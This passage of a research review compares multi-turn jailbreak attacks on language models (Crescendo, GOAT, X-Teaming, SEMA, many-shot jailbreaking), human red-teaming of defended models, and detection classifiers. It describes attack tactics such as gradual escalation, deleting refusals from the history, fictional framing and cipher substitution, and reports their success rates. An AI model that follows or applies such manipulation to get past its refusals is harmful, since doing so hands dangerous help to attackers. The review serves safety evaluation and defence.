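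The tool ran ten separate conversations per task, each with up to ten rounds. On 50 tasks from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and at least once on 98% of tasks. The figures for Gemini Pro were 82.6% and 100%. PAIR, an attack in which a model keeps refining a single message, succeeded against GPT-4 in 40.0% of tries and on 76% of tasks.

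Some successful attacks needed only one turn. For another set of 15 tasks and five models, Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns that any successful attack took, which was one in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations. Most of these were requests for misinformation, which the models evidently had little training to refuse.

To test whether the earlier turns mattered, the researchers analyzed one short conversation meant to get Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked about the general subject, the second narrowed it to the word, and the third asked the model to use the word but did not name it. The researchers compared the probability that the reply began with "Sure", which usually leads to compliance, with the probability that it began with "I", which usually opens a refusal.

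| Messages sent | Chance that the model complied with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then a version of the third that names the word | Under 1% |

Chen and colleagues' study of DialoGPT lacked a control of this kind. In this test, the history made a very large difference. In the last row, wording that pointed back to the model's own text succeeded where wording that spelled out the request failed. But this is one conversation with one model about a swear word, and the measure covers only the first word of the reply.

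### Human attackers against defended models

In the summer of 2024, the data company Scale AI tested whether people could get past defences that had stopped almost all automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reports the results for 240 requests from HarmBench, another standard set. The attackers were professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat window, with 30 minutes per attempt and up to three people trying each request. An attempt counted as a success only if at least one human reviewer accepted it and a check by GPT-4o then confirmed it.

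All the defences were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of them. In the table, a request counts as a success for the automated attacks if any of the six worked.

| Defence | Human attackers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (alters the model's internal states to block harmful output) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
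| LAT (trains the model against disturbances to its internal states) | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA (trains the model to refuse partway through a reply) | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET (a commercial model that also works on internal states) | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different setup, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. DERTA did worst against human attackers, even though its training addressed the shallowness that Qi and colleagues had described.

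The comparison changes both the attacker, from a program to a person, and the format, from a single message to a conversation. Of the successful human attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn, but no group of human attackers was limited to one. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contest between people and machines, because the two had different limits on time and access. The study does show that passing the automated tests was a poor guide to how well a model would resist a skilled person with half an hour.

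The attackers labelled each success with its main tactic. A series of turns that each look harmless, which Li and colleagues liken to Crescendo, worked against all four defences. Disguising the wording and asking directly also worked against all four.

Their comments on the individual models also show how a refusal can spoil the rest of a conversation. RR blocks harmful answers by replying with nonsense, and one attacker reported that a single such reply ruined everything after it and forced a restart. Others found it very hard to get LAT to cooperate again once it had started refusing, while one could often persuade DERTA to comply after a refusal. The crowdworkers who attacked BlenderBot had less reason to worry that one bad turn would spoil the conversation.

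### Automated attackers from GOAT to SEMA

The programs that came after Crescendo differ mainly in how they plan and in what they learn from the target's replies.

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, October 2024) presents Meta's GOAT, which gives an attacker model a choice of known jailbreak techniques. Some steer the opening or wording of the reply, some hide the request among harmless ones, and some wrap it in fiction. The attacker is a general-purpose model trained to be helpful whatever the request, so it is unlikely to refuse the job. Before each message, it writes down what the last reply contained, how far the conversation has progressed and which technique to use next. The target sees only the message. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, the attacker mostly opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques in the last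 turn.

Pavlova and colleagues had GOAT attempt each of 100 requests in ten conversations of up to five turns. At least one conversation succeeded for 97% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. GOAT also beat their reconstruction of Crescendo on every target, though the five-turn limit puts attacks that build up slowly, such as Crescendo, at a disadvantage.

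*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the attacker's work among four components. A planner writes several plans for each request, each with a character for the user to play, a setting and a path from neutral topics to the goal. An attacker model carries out a plan while reading the replies. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (refusal or irrelevance) to 5 (full compliance). If the score falls from one turn to the next, an optimizer rewrites the last message and tries again.

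X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, using ten plans per request and up to seven turns. With fifty plans and ten turns, it succeeded on 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A request counted as a success if any plan worked, which could take hundreds of messages.

On a version of Llama 3 with extra training against multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 19.5% with a limit of two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because long conversations dilute the context, but all their percentages in this test are multiples of 1/41, so the drop is probably two requests out of 41. Allowing a single rewrite had a clearer effect, raising success from 70.7% to 92.7%.

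SEMA, an attacker from the University of Rochester and Microsoft, doesn't read the replies at all. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained a model to write the whole series of messages in advance. If *g* is the request, *xᵢ* the attacker's messages and *yᵢ* the target's replies, the difference from GOAT is:

- GOAT draws each message xᵢ from p(xᵢ | g, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁).
- SEMA draws x₁, x₂, …, xₙ together from p(x₁, …, xₙ | g).

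The target's replies affect SEMA only during training. After a first stage that stops the attacker model from refusing to write attacks, Feng and colleagues send each series of messages to a practice target, and another model scores the last reply:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and alignment measures how well the reply answers the original request. If a reply scores 0.9 for both risk and detail but 0.1 for alignment, the reward is only 0.09. A reply that scores 0.6 for both risk and detail and 1 for alignment gets a reward of 0.6.

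Alignment is meant to prevent what Feng and colleagues call intent drift, in which a conversation moves to a harmless subject. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets never refused but which never worked as jailbreaks. SEMA learns to choose a whole series of messages for their effect on the last reply, whereas Yu and Sagae trained their trigger only for its effect on the next reply.

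With one try per request, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three models, compared with 39.9% for Crescendo, 36.0% for X-Teaming and 22.6% for GOAT. Feng and colleagues had trained it on 80% of the AdvBench requests, but it did almost as well on HarmBench (75.0%). It succeeded less often against OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, at 36.0% or 57.7% on AdvBench depending on the judge.

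The comparison is unfair to attacks that build on the target's replies. Feng and colleagues ran most of these attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, and X-Teaming against GPT-4o, then apparently sent the resulting messages to the other targets. Crescendo's messages therefore referred to replies that two of the three targets had never written. The fairest comparison is on GPT-4.1-mini itself, where SEMA still led Crescendo by 83.3% to 48.5%.

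### Equal budgets and shared judges

GOAT beat Crescendo in tests by Pavlova and colleagues but lost to it in tests by Feng and colleagues. Such reversals are common because each study sets its own limits on turns and attempts and its own standard for success. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o on HarmBench is 46.0% in Rahman and colleagues' comparison and 74.2% in a later comparison.

That later comparison is *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026), a Berkeley study that rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts so that they could run under the same conditions. Besides Crescendo and X-Teaming, it covers Chain of Attack, which steers each message closer in meaning to the goal; Foot-In-The-Door, which plans increasingly harmful messages; and ActorBreaker, which approaches the request through people or things connected with it. It doesn't cover GOAT or SEMA.

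Zhang, Wei and colleagues first ran each attack with its own judge and the settings from its own paper, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then allowed every attack ten messages and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own settings and judge | GPT-4o, ten messages and three judges | GPT-5, own settings and judge | GPT-5, ten messages and three judges |
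|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door owed much of their apparent strength to lenient judges. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker relied more on restarting with another plan. Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the five, lost the least of its apparent strength.

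Zhang, Wei and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks. The part that writes the messages made the most difference, while rewriting failed messages and deciding when to retry or restart brought smaller gains. The two best message writers, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, were the two that read the target's replies before each message, whereas the other three attacks plan ahead. This suggests the opposite of SEMA's results. No study has compared SEMA with Crescendo under these conditions, so it is still unclear how much an attacker gains from reading the replies.

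Varied plans turned out to matter less than they seem to. Running Crescendo repeatedly with more randomness in its word choice eventually did about as well as giving X-Teaming a new plan each time. Combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewriting and retry rules beat both original methods on 19 of 21 models, and beat Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points on several, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout.

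GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was much harder to attack than GPT-4o, but with ten messages and three judges, the best attack still succeeded on a quarter of the requests. The figures for commercial models such as GPT-5 may reflect filters around the model as well as its refusal training. None of the figures cover the leading models released since May 2026.

### The early features in their later form

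The table compares two early automated attacks with the four later ones.

| Attack | Goal | Reads the target's replies | Feedback during the conversation | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher against Gopher (2022) | Any offensive reply | Yes | None | Writes the next message |
| Chen et al.'s attack (2023) | Any toxic reply | Yes | None | Writes the next message |
| Crescendo, automated (2024) | One given task | Yes | A judge's estimate of success | Deletes the refused message and tries another |
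| GOAT (2024) | One given request | Yes | The attacker's own notes | Can switch technique |
| X-Teaming (2025) | One given request | Yes | A score from 1 to 5 | Rewrites the message if the score fell |
| SEMA (2026) | One given request | No | None | Continues with its prepared messages |

Attacks in both generations escalate, but Chen et al.'s attack moved towards hostile messages, whereas in Crescendo the user's tone stays mild while the content of the conversation moves towards the goal. This difference makes sense given the targets. DialoGPT often matched the tone of what it read, so the attacker had to supply some hostility. An assistant that knows how to do something harmful can explain it in answer to a polite question, and an openly hostile or criminal message is more likely to be refused.

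Crescendo's mild messages have early counterparts in the open questions that Xu and colleagues suggested to crowdworkers, Yu and Sagae's trigger, and Si and colleagues' ToxicBuddy. But in each of these cases the harm was in the chatbot's reply, and one message was often enough. A jailbreak usually has to hide a purpose, and several turns let the attacker spread that purpose out so that no single message reveals it.

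GOAT and the attacker that Perez and colleagues used against Gopher are the closest match in design. Both are ordinary language models that follow a written description of their role and read the whole conversation before each message. GOAT also has a specific goal and a list of techniques, and it writes out its reasoning about what to do next.

In both periods, the target's own words helped the attack. Gopher kept up its angry character although the attacker hadn't planned to use this, whereas Crescendo deliberately relies on the effect. Crescendo's attacker asks the model to continue its own text, so the user's messages contain little that a filter could catch. When Russinovich and colleagues replayed messages that had worked on one model to GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, the attack still succeeded on most tasks, but usually less often, and it almost never succeeded on two. Some of the messages referred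 to text that the second model hadn't written. SEMA doesn't rely on this effect, since its messages have to make sense whatever the target replies.

The early automated attacks had no counterpart to backtracking, in which the attacker deletes a refusal from the dialogue history and continues from the point where the model was still cooperating. Many chat services make this possible by letting users edit a message. If a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, a refusal left in the history makes further refusals more likely. With GPT-4 as the target, Russinovich and colleagues found that some tasks became hard without backtracking and that extra turns only partly made up for it, though a misinformation task succeeded every time either way. Backtracking would have been of little use against DialoGPT, because a harmless reply didn't commit it to staying harmless the way a refusal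 can commit an assistant to refusing.

Russinovich and colleagues' results also show that the early measure of success is poorly suited to attacks with a fixed goal. They scored replies with both the Perspective API and a judge model. When the request was for instructions to make an improvised weapon, the judge's highest score for a GPT-4 reply was 90 out of 100, while Perspective's highest was 0.15. Under the threshold of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, all of GPT-4's replies would have counted as harmless.

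### What the reference lists show

The reference lists of the Crescendo, Scale AI and GOAT papers show little direct use of the early work.

The revised version of the Crescendo paper has 36 references, none of them to Xu and colleagues, Perez and colleagues or Chen and colleagues. Russinovich and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a relatively new topic and compare their attack with other jailbreaks and with the psychology of persuasion. Crescendo resembles the early attacks, but this evidence doesn't show that it derives from them. The earlier work could still have influenced it through talks, colleagues or other papers.

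In the Scale AI study, Li and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues for a method that Perez and colleagues used in experiments with single questions. The method is one of the study's six automated attacks, and it succeeded on 1.7% of requests against RR, 3.8% against LAT and 16.2% against DERTA. The study doesn't cite Xu and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

GOAT has the clearest link to the early attacks. Pavlova and colleagues list Perez and colleagues among earlier work on multi-turn attacks and say it is unknown how well their method would work on modern models. But they describe the method as a model fine-tuned for multi-turn attacks, which merges two experiments. Perez and colleagues trained attackers to ask single questions, and their conversational attacker was only prompted, much like GOAT. Pavlova and colleagues say human red-teamers inspired them. They cite Perez and colleagues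 but show no sign of having built on that work, and they don't cite Xu and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues' work is indirectly connected to GOAT and the Scale AI study, because Perez and colleagues used its Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection for their example conversations and classifier.

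## Does the conversation itself weaken the model, or does it only give the attacker more tries?

Many studies of multi-turn attacks count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful, so an attacker with ten turns has up to ten chances. Earlier turns may also make the model more likely to fail at later ones. If only the number of tries matters, a developer can find the same weaknesses by sending many single messages, but if the conversation itself weakens the model, some failures will appear only after a particular series of turns.

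### Five tries at one in ten

If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in five replies is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

The best attacker that Chen and colleagues trained drew a toxic reply from DialoGPT in 42% of its five-turn conversations. A chatbot with no memory would produce the same rate if it gave a toxic reply to about 10.3% of messages, since 1 − (1 − 0.103)⁵ ≈ 0.42. That is close to the 8.27% that Si and colleagues reached on DialoGPT with single messages.

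The same calculation for other sources of messages shows how much the rate per reply must have varied. All of these conversations had five turns and were with the medium-sized DialoGPT.

| Source of the user's messages | Conversations with a toxic reply | Rate per reply that would explain this |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made sentences from three collections | 2–4% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Attacker trained on sentences at random | 10% | 2.1% |
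| Attacker trained on sentences in rising order of toxicity | 42% | 10.3% |

Every source had five tries, so the number of tries can't explain the differences between the rows. But the messages differed too, and the most successful attacker sent the most hostile ones. If pᵢ is the chance that the reply to the *i*-th message is toxic, the general formula is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

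Suppose an attacker gets ruder with each of five messages, which would draw a toxic reply 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 26% of the time if sent separately. The formula again gives a 42% chance of at least one toxic reply. Toxic replies become more likely with each turn, and most come near the end, although the conversation history has no effect on any reply.

Both calculations assume that all conversations are equally likely to go wrong. If half of them could never go wrong, the other half would need toxic replies to about 31% of messages to reach the same total, or 15% averaged over all conversations. Explaining the result without an effect of the history therefore requires a higher average rate when conversations differ in risk.

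Chen and colleagues' claim that single-message tests miss 82% of the opening sentences that led to a toxic reply in conversation also depends on the number of tries. If each opener had the same 18% chance of getting a toxic reply each time it was sent on its own, five tries would have caught 63% of them and missed 37%. Some openers are probably much more provocative than others, so five tries would have caught fewer than 63%. The share missed after five tries lies between 37% and 82%, and only repeating the test could narrow the range.

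### Equal tries, with and without the history

A researcher can measure the effect of the conversation history by taking one message from an attack, having the model answer it several hundred times with the earlier conversation and several hundred times without it, and comparing the failure rates. Because the message and the number of tries are the same, any difference comes from the history. Russinovich and colleagues tested one Crescendo conversation with Llama 2 this way, and the history made a very large difference.

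The method is hard to apply to attacks like Crescendo, because their later messages often refer back to the model's own text. A message asking the model to expand on its last answer makes no sense without that answer. The researcher has to substitute another message, such as the full request in plain words, so the comparison changes the message as well as the history.

A second kind of comparison avoids this problem by testing whole attacks. One attacker gets a conversation of several turns, and another gets the same number of separate, single-message attempts. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025) compares automated attacks this way on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using a standard set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT. It concludes that multi-turn attacks do about as well as repeated single-turn ones once the attacker can learn from the target's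 refusals.

This is the most direct evidence that conversations mainly supply extra tries. It suggests that part of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from comparing many attempts with one. But the history could still affect the model's replies. Suppose a direct request succeeds 10% of the time and an attacker may send ten messages. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Another attacker could use nine messages for harmless groundwork that raises the tenth message's chance of success from 10% to 65%. The two attacks would succeed equally often, but in the second the history would have made the model more than six times as likely to comply with the final request.

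The result is therefore more useful for deciding how to use a limited number of tries than for explaining how the model works. Building up a conversation may help little if an attacker can retry freely, but it may help a lot if a few refusals could lose them the account, since the groundwork need not provoke any. The benefit also depends on the attacker's skill at using a conversation, and an automated attacker may be less skilled at this than the professionals in Scale AI's study.

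### The same conversation in one message

Another way to test whether the turns matter is to put all the attacker's messages into one. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with the 537 successful conversations that Scale AI had released from its study of human attackers. They asked the model to respond to each item in the combined message in order, and tried formatting the items as bullet points, a numbered list and computer code. Leaving out the model's replies cut the average length from 2,732 tokens to 1,096.

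GPT-4o scored each final answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. Ha and colleagues counted a score of 0.25 or higher as a success, the threshold that best matched the judgement of two safety experts. The table shows the share of successes.

| Target | Original conversation | Bullet points | Numbered list | Code | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
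| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |

The single message did better than the original conversation in six of the twelve comparisons that used one layout, and worse in the other six. It always did better on Mistral and always worse on Llama. Putting a conversation into one message therefore often preserves its success and sometimes raises it. But Ha and colleagues' headline figure, an improvement of up to 17.5 percentage points, comes from the last column, which compares the best of three single-message attempts with one run of the original conversation and so gives the single-message attack two extra tries.

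The last column also shows that the formula for repeated tries can overestimate success. If the three layouts had succeeded or failed independently, at least one would have worked on 99% of the requests to GPT-4o and 94% of those to Llama, but the actual figures were 89.0% and 70.6%. Evidently, some requests failed in all three layouts while others worked in any of them. When requests differ this much, each additional try adds less than the formula predicts.

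Ha and colleagues also used a stricter measure, how often an answer received the maximum score of 1, and the single message did worse on it than the original conversation in ten of the twelve comparisons. For GPT-4o mini, the share of answers with the maximum score fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The single message asks for many answers at once, which may leave less room for the harmful one, though Ha and colleagues did not test this. One message is about as good as a conversation at getting some harmful content, but a conversation seems better at getting a complete answer.

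The design limits what the test can show in two ways. Ha and colleagues sent other models messages that human attackers had written for defended versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The original conversations could not adapt to the new models, so the test underrates what a live attacker could do. Each folded message also depends on an earlier conversation, in which a person spent up to half an hour finding a series of messages that succeeded.

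A folded message also contains the build-up. The model answers the items in order, so its answers to the early, harmless ones come before its answer to the last one and can influence it. Folding removes the boundaries between turns and the attacker's chance to react, but it keeps much of the gradual approach. The results suggest that this approach can work without separate turns, though they don't show that it is unnecessary.

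Some tactics did depend on the conversation. Telling the model to carry on from its refusal seemed to need several turns, as one would expect, because a conversation folded into one message contains no refusal to carry on from. But distracting instructions worked better in a single message.

### The same content in one turn and in several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, wrote attacks that could be sent in one message or spread over several without changing the wording. Each attack used a word-substitution cipher, in which the attacker replaces the revealing words of a request with harmless ones and supplies a key. The single-turn version put the key and the disguised request in one message, while the multi-turn version gave the key piece by piece and put the request in the last message.

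They tested 382 attacks on eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, three versions of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3, and labelled the answers by hand. On average, the single-turn version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%. Splitting the message made little difference overall, and the gap could be due to chance.

The gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks was wider when Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that the model had deciphered. Of these, 28.7% succeeded in one turn and 36.1% in several. The difference was larger when the attack also asked for the answer in cipher (38.6% against 54.1%) than when it didn't (22.9% against 26.7%). Gibbs and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks are harder for the model to follow, so the overall results understate how effective they are. But the way a model answers or refuses may be what shows that it understood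 the request, so leaving out the other attacks can also distort the comparison.

Individual models showed larger differences between the two formats, and in both directions. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only in a single turn, and none worked only over several. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that testing a model in one format can miss many failures in the other.

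However, they ran each attack only once per format, and a model that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes respond differently to the same attack. Suppose the format makes no difference and each attack succeeds two times out of three in either format. Out of nine attacks, on average four would succeed in both formats, four in only one, and one in neither. Half of the eight that succeeded at least once would then seem to depend on the format, which is exactly the total share for Claude 3 Opus.

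Chance alone should not make the differences favour one format, and the Opus figures do lean towards several turns. But those figures are consistent with a total of only twelve successful attacks, of which five worked only over several turns, one worked only in a single turn and six worked in both formats. If that total is right, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation may have affected the size of the differences, but think it unlikely to explain all of them because several models clearly favoured one format.

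This study isolates the effect of splitting a message. In its multi-turn version, the target mostly acknowledges parts of a key until the last turn. Unlike in a Crescendo conversation, its earlier answers don't lead towards the goal. The small average difference is evidence that extra turns matter little when they don't build towards the goal. The study doesn't test attacks that use the model's own earlier answers.

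### Hundreds of invented exchanges

The clearest evidence that conversation history can weaken a model comes from an attack that needs only one message. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the attacker fills the model's input with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, then adds a real request. The paper reports that this worked on many prominent models of the time, including Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

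Each attempt is one message and one reply, so a longer history gives the attacker no extra tries. Only the number of invented exchanges changes. A small number usually fails, according to a summary by Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, but the chance of a harmful reply rises as the number grows. Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law up to hundreds of exchanges, so doubling the number changes the measured effect by the same factor whether it goes from 16 to 32 or from 128 to 256.

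The explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without further training. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that performance on harmless tasks improved with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack. The attack thus appears to exploit a general ability that makes the models useful, and that ability works on whatever the conversation history contains.

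The early chatbots did something similar on a smaller scale when they copied the tone of earlier messages. This copying may also partly explain why offensive replies became more common over Gopher's conversations. But many-shot jailbreaking became possible only when developers greatly increased the amount of text a model can process at once. BlenderBot's 128-token limit was too small for it, and Gopher's prompt would have left room for only a short series of exchanges.

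Many-shot jailbreaking is also a poor guide to ordinary multi-turn jailbreaks. In its history, the assistant repeatedly complies with harmful requests, while in a Crescendo conversation it mostly gives harmless answers on a related subject. Five or ten turns are also few compared with hundreds of examples, and Schaeffer's summary suggests that so few would usually have little effect. Many-shot jailbreaking shows that context alone can undermine refusal training, but not that the same process explains attacks of ordinary length.

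### What changes inside the model

Researchers can avoid the problem of repeated tries by looking at a model's internal states. They can keep a reply fixed, change the conversation before it, and see whether the model represents the same words differently.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, did this with five successful Crescendo conversations. They carried them out by hand because automatic judges didn't always apply their criteria for success correctly. The targets were the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the version of it with circuit breakers, the defence called RR in Scale AI's study. If a conversation consists of messages p₁ to pₙ and replies r₁ to rₙ, they recorded the internal states at the tokens of the last reply, rₙ, after giving the model:

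- only the last message, pₙ;
- the last two turns, so that the model reads pₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁ and pₙ before the reply;
- and so on, back to the whole conversation.

To interpret the states, they trained a classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. It labelled more than 99% of the held-out tokens correctly. They seem to have split the data by token rather than by exchange, so the classifier may have been trained on other parts of the replies it was tested on, which would inflate this figure. They then measured what share of the last reply's tokens the classifier labelled as harmful.

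The share tended to fall as Bullwinkel and colleagues added earlier turns, usually most sharply from one turn to two. One of the five conversations was an exception. The share rose again when they replaced the whole history with a direct statement of the harmful request, although the reply was the same. They suggest that each message in a Crescendo attack keeps the model's internal states in a region that corresponds to harmless text, so neither its refusals nor the circuit breakers are triggered.

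Two further tests examined which part of the history was responsible. The first put the entire conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked, so the model doesn't seem to be influenced more by its own earlier words than by the same words from a user. The second prevented the model from using its earlier replies when writing the last one. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others, which suggests that the user's messages sometimes account for most of the attack's effect.

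These tests show that conversation history affects the model's internal states in a way that extra tries can't, but they don't show that this changes its behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an existing reply and didn't measure how much more likely the model was to write it with each added turn. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study can't show whether failed attacks produce the same change. The researchers also acknowledge that a classifier trained on single exchanges may respond to some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation.

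### A harmful conversation that looks harmless

Husieva and Alvarez seem to reach the opposite result. They studied three attacks, Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. ActorAttack approaches a harmful goal through a network of linked characters. For each attack, they also generated harmless conversations on matching topics. They computed a direction **v** from the average internal states in the harmful and harmless conversations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refused and answered prompts. They read these states at the end of the user's message, before the model replies. A new conversation's score is its position along **v**. They used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of conversation. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one,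 so 0.5 means the scores are useless and 1 means perfect separation.

The separation was weak in early turns and much better in middle and late turns, above all for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model, because the model's states increasingly distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. But this distinction is only weakly related to the signal associated with whether an attack succeeds.

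Some of the improvement may come from the messages themselves, since, as Husieva and Alvarez point out, late messages in an attack tend to state the harmful purpose more openly. Their controls suggest that the history also contributes. They compared the full conversation with the last message alone, with a harmful request after several turns of harmless filler, and with the whole conversation in one message. The full conversation consistently gave the best separation. Filler of the same length did worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

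The two studies can both be right because they measured harm differently. Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers. A single harmful request produces (1, 0) and a single harmless one (0, 0). At the end of a long conversation, a harmful request produces (0.2, 1) and a harmless one (0.2, 0). A classifier trained on single requests would use only the first number and label both conversations harmless, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier tended to do. Comparing the conversations with each other would separate them perfectly by the second number. In that case the model's state does encode the harm, but in a form that a classifier trained on single requests doesn't detect.

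The two studies also examined internal states at different points, Bullwinkel and colleagues at the tokens of the reply and Husieva and Alvarez at the end of the message before it. This may explain a smaller disagreement about the effect of putting the whole conversation into one user message. Doing so made almost no difference to the states in the reply, but it generally weakened the separation at the end of the message. Husieva and Alvarez covered more models and attacks, but neither study intervened on the internal states to see whether the model's behaviour would change. It remains unclear whether the model fails to register the harm or registers it without refusing.

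### Running the test on the early chatbots

The early studies can't settle this question for refusal-trained assistants, and their published results don't settle it for the models they tested either. In the Gopher conversations and in Chen and colleagues' attacks, the messages changed along with the history, so their effects can't be separated. Chen and colleagues compared identical messages with and without a history only once, using five questions and a single run of each.

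The missing experiment would be easy to run, because DialoGPT and BlenderBot are small and publicly available and Xu and colleagues' 180 hostile conversation histories already exist. A researcher could have each chatbot answer the last message of every history many times, with the earlier messages in place, with a harmless conversation of the same length instead, and with no earlier messages. Detecting a rise in unsafe replies from 5% to 10% four times out of five would take about 430 independent replies in each condition. Replies to the same history aren't independent, because they share whatever makes that history provocative, so the test would need more than 430 if it used several replies per history.

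For BlenderBot, the test could show only the influence of about the last three turns, because the model can't read further back. For DialoGPT, it could show how much of the 42% came from the conversation. If the conversation did have an effect, it would probably be because such chatbots copy the tone and subject of earlier turns. An assistant with refusal training can fail because of a history that contains nothing hostile, so its susceptibility needs to be measured separately.

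## Which of the early defences carried over?

The researchers who attacked the early chatbots also looked for ways to protect them. Some defences sit outside the model, such as a classifier that screens the chatbot's messages, while others change the model through training. The external defences carried over most easily to later assistants, because a filter works the same way whether or not the model has learned to refuse. But harmful help is harder to detect than offensive language, so newer filters have to examine more of the conversation.

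### Classifiers that read the conversation

Xu and colleagues measured how much a classifier gains from training on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, in which crowdworkers were deliberately attacking chatbots. They scored each classifier by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2T / (2T + M + A)

Here T is the number of offensive messages the classifier catches, M the number it misses and A the number of safe messages it flags. On test conversations from the collection, classifiers trained on other data scored at most 61.5%. Training on the collection raised the score to 78.3% with only the latest message as input, and to 80.8% with the earlier messages included.

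Most of the gain therefore came from training on attacks, and the conversation history added only 2.5 points. This weakens one early argument for reading the history. Perez and colleagues got poor accuracy from the Perspective API and similar tools, and noted that these tools ignored the earlier messages. But Perspective was also built for online comments, not attacks on chatbots, and that mismatch may have mattered more.

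Perez and colleagues preferred their own classifier to Xu and colleagues' because of its higher F1, 87.5% against 80.8%. The two figures probably measure different things, with the 87.5% being the score for recognising safe messages. Perez and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84.5%, which means about 403 errors on the collection's 2,598 test messages. Only 944 of those messages were offensive, so even a classifier that caught them all but made 403 errors would have an F1 of 1,888 / (1,888 + 403), or 82%, for offensive messages. The two classifiers were almost equal in accuracy.

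For jailbreaks, conversation history seems to matter more. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm if any turn of a conversation looks harmful. When it scored each user message alone, it missed 6.3% of the harmful conversations and raised a false alarm on 51.2% of the harmless ones. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, those rates fell to 4.2% and 22.0%. The percentages fit a test of 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless, which would mean that false alarms fell from 42 to 18. A rival detector in the same test flagged every conversation, so it missed no harmful ones.

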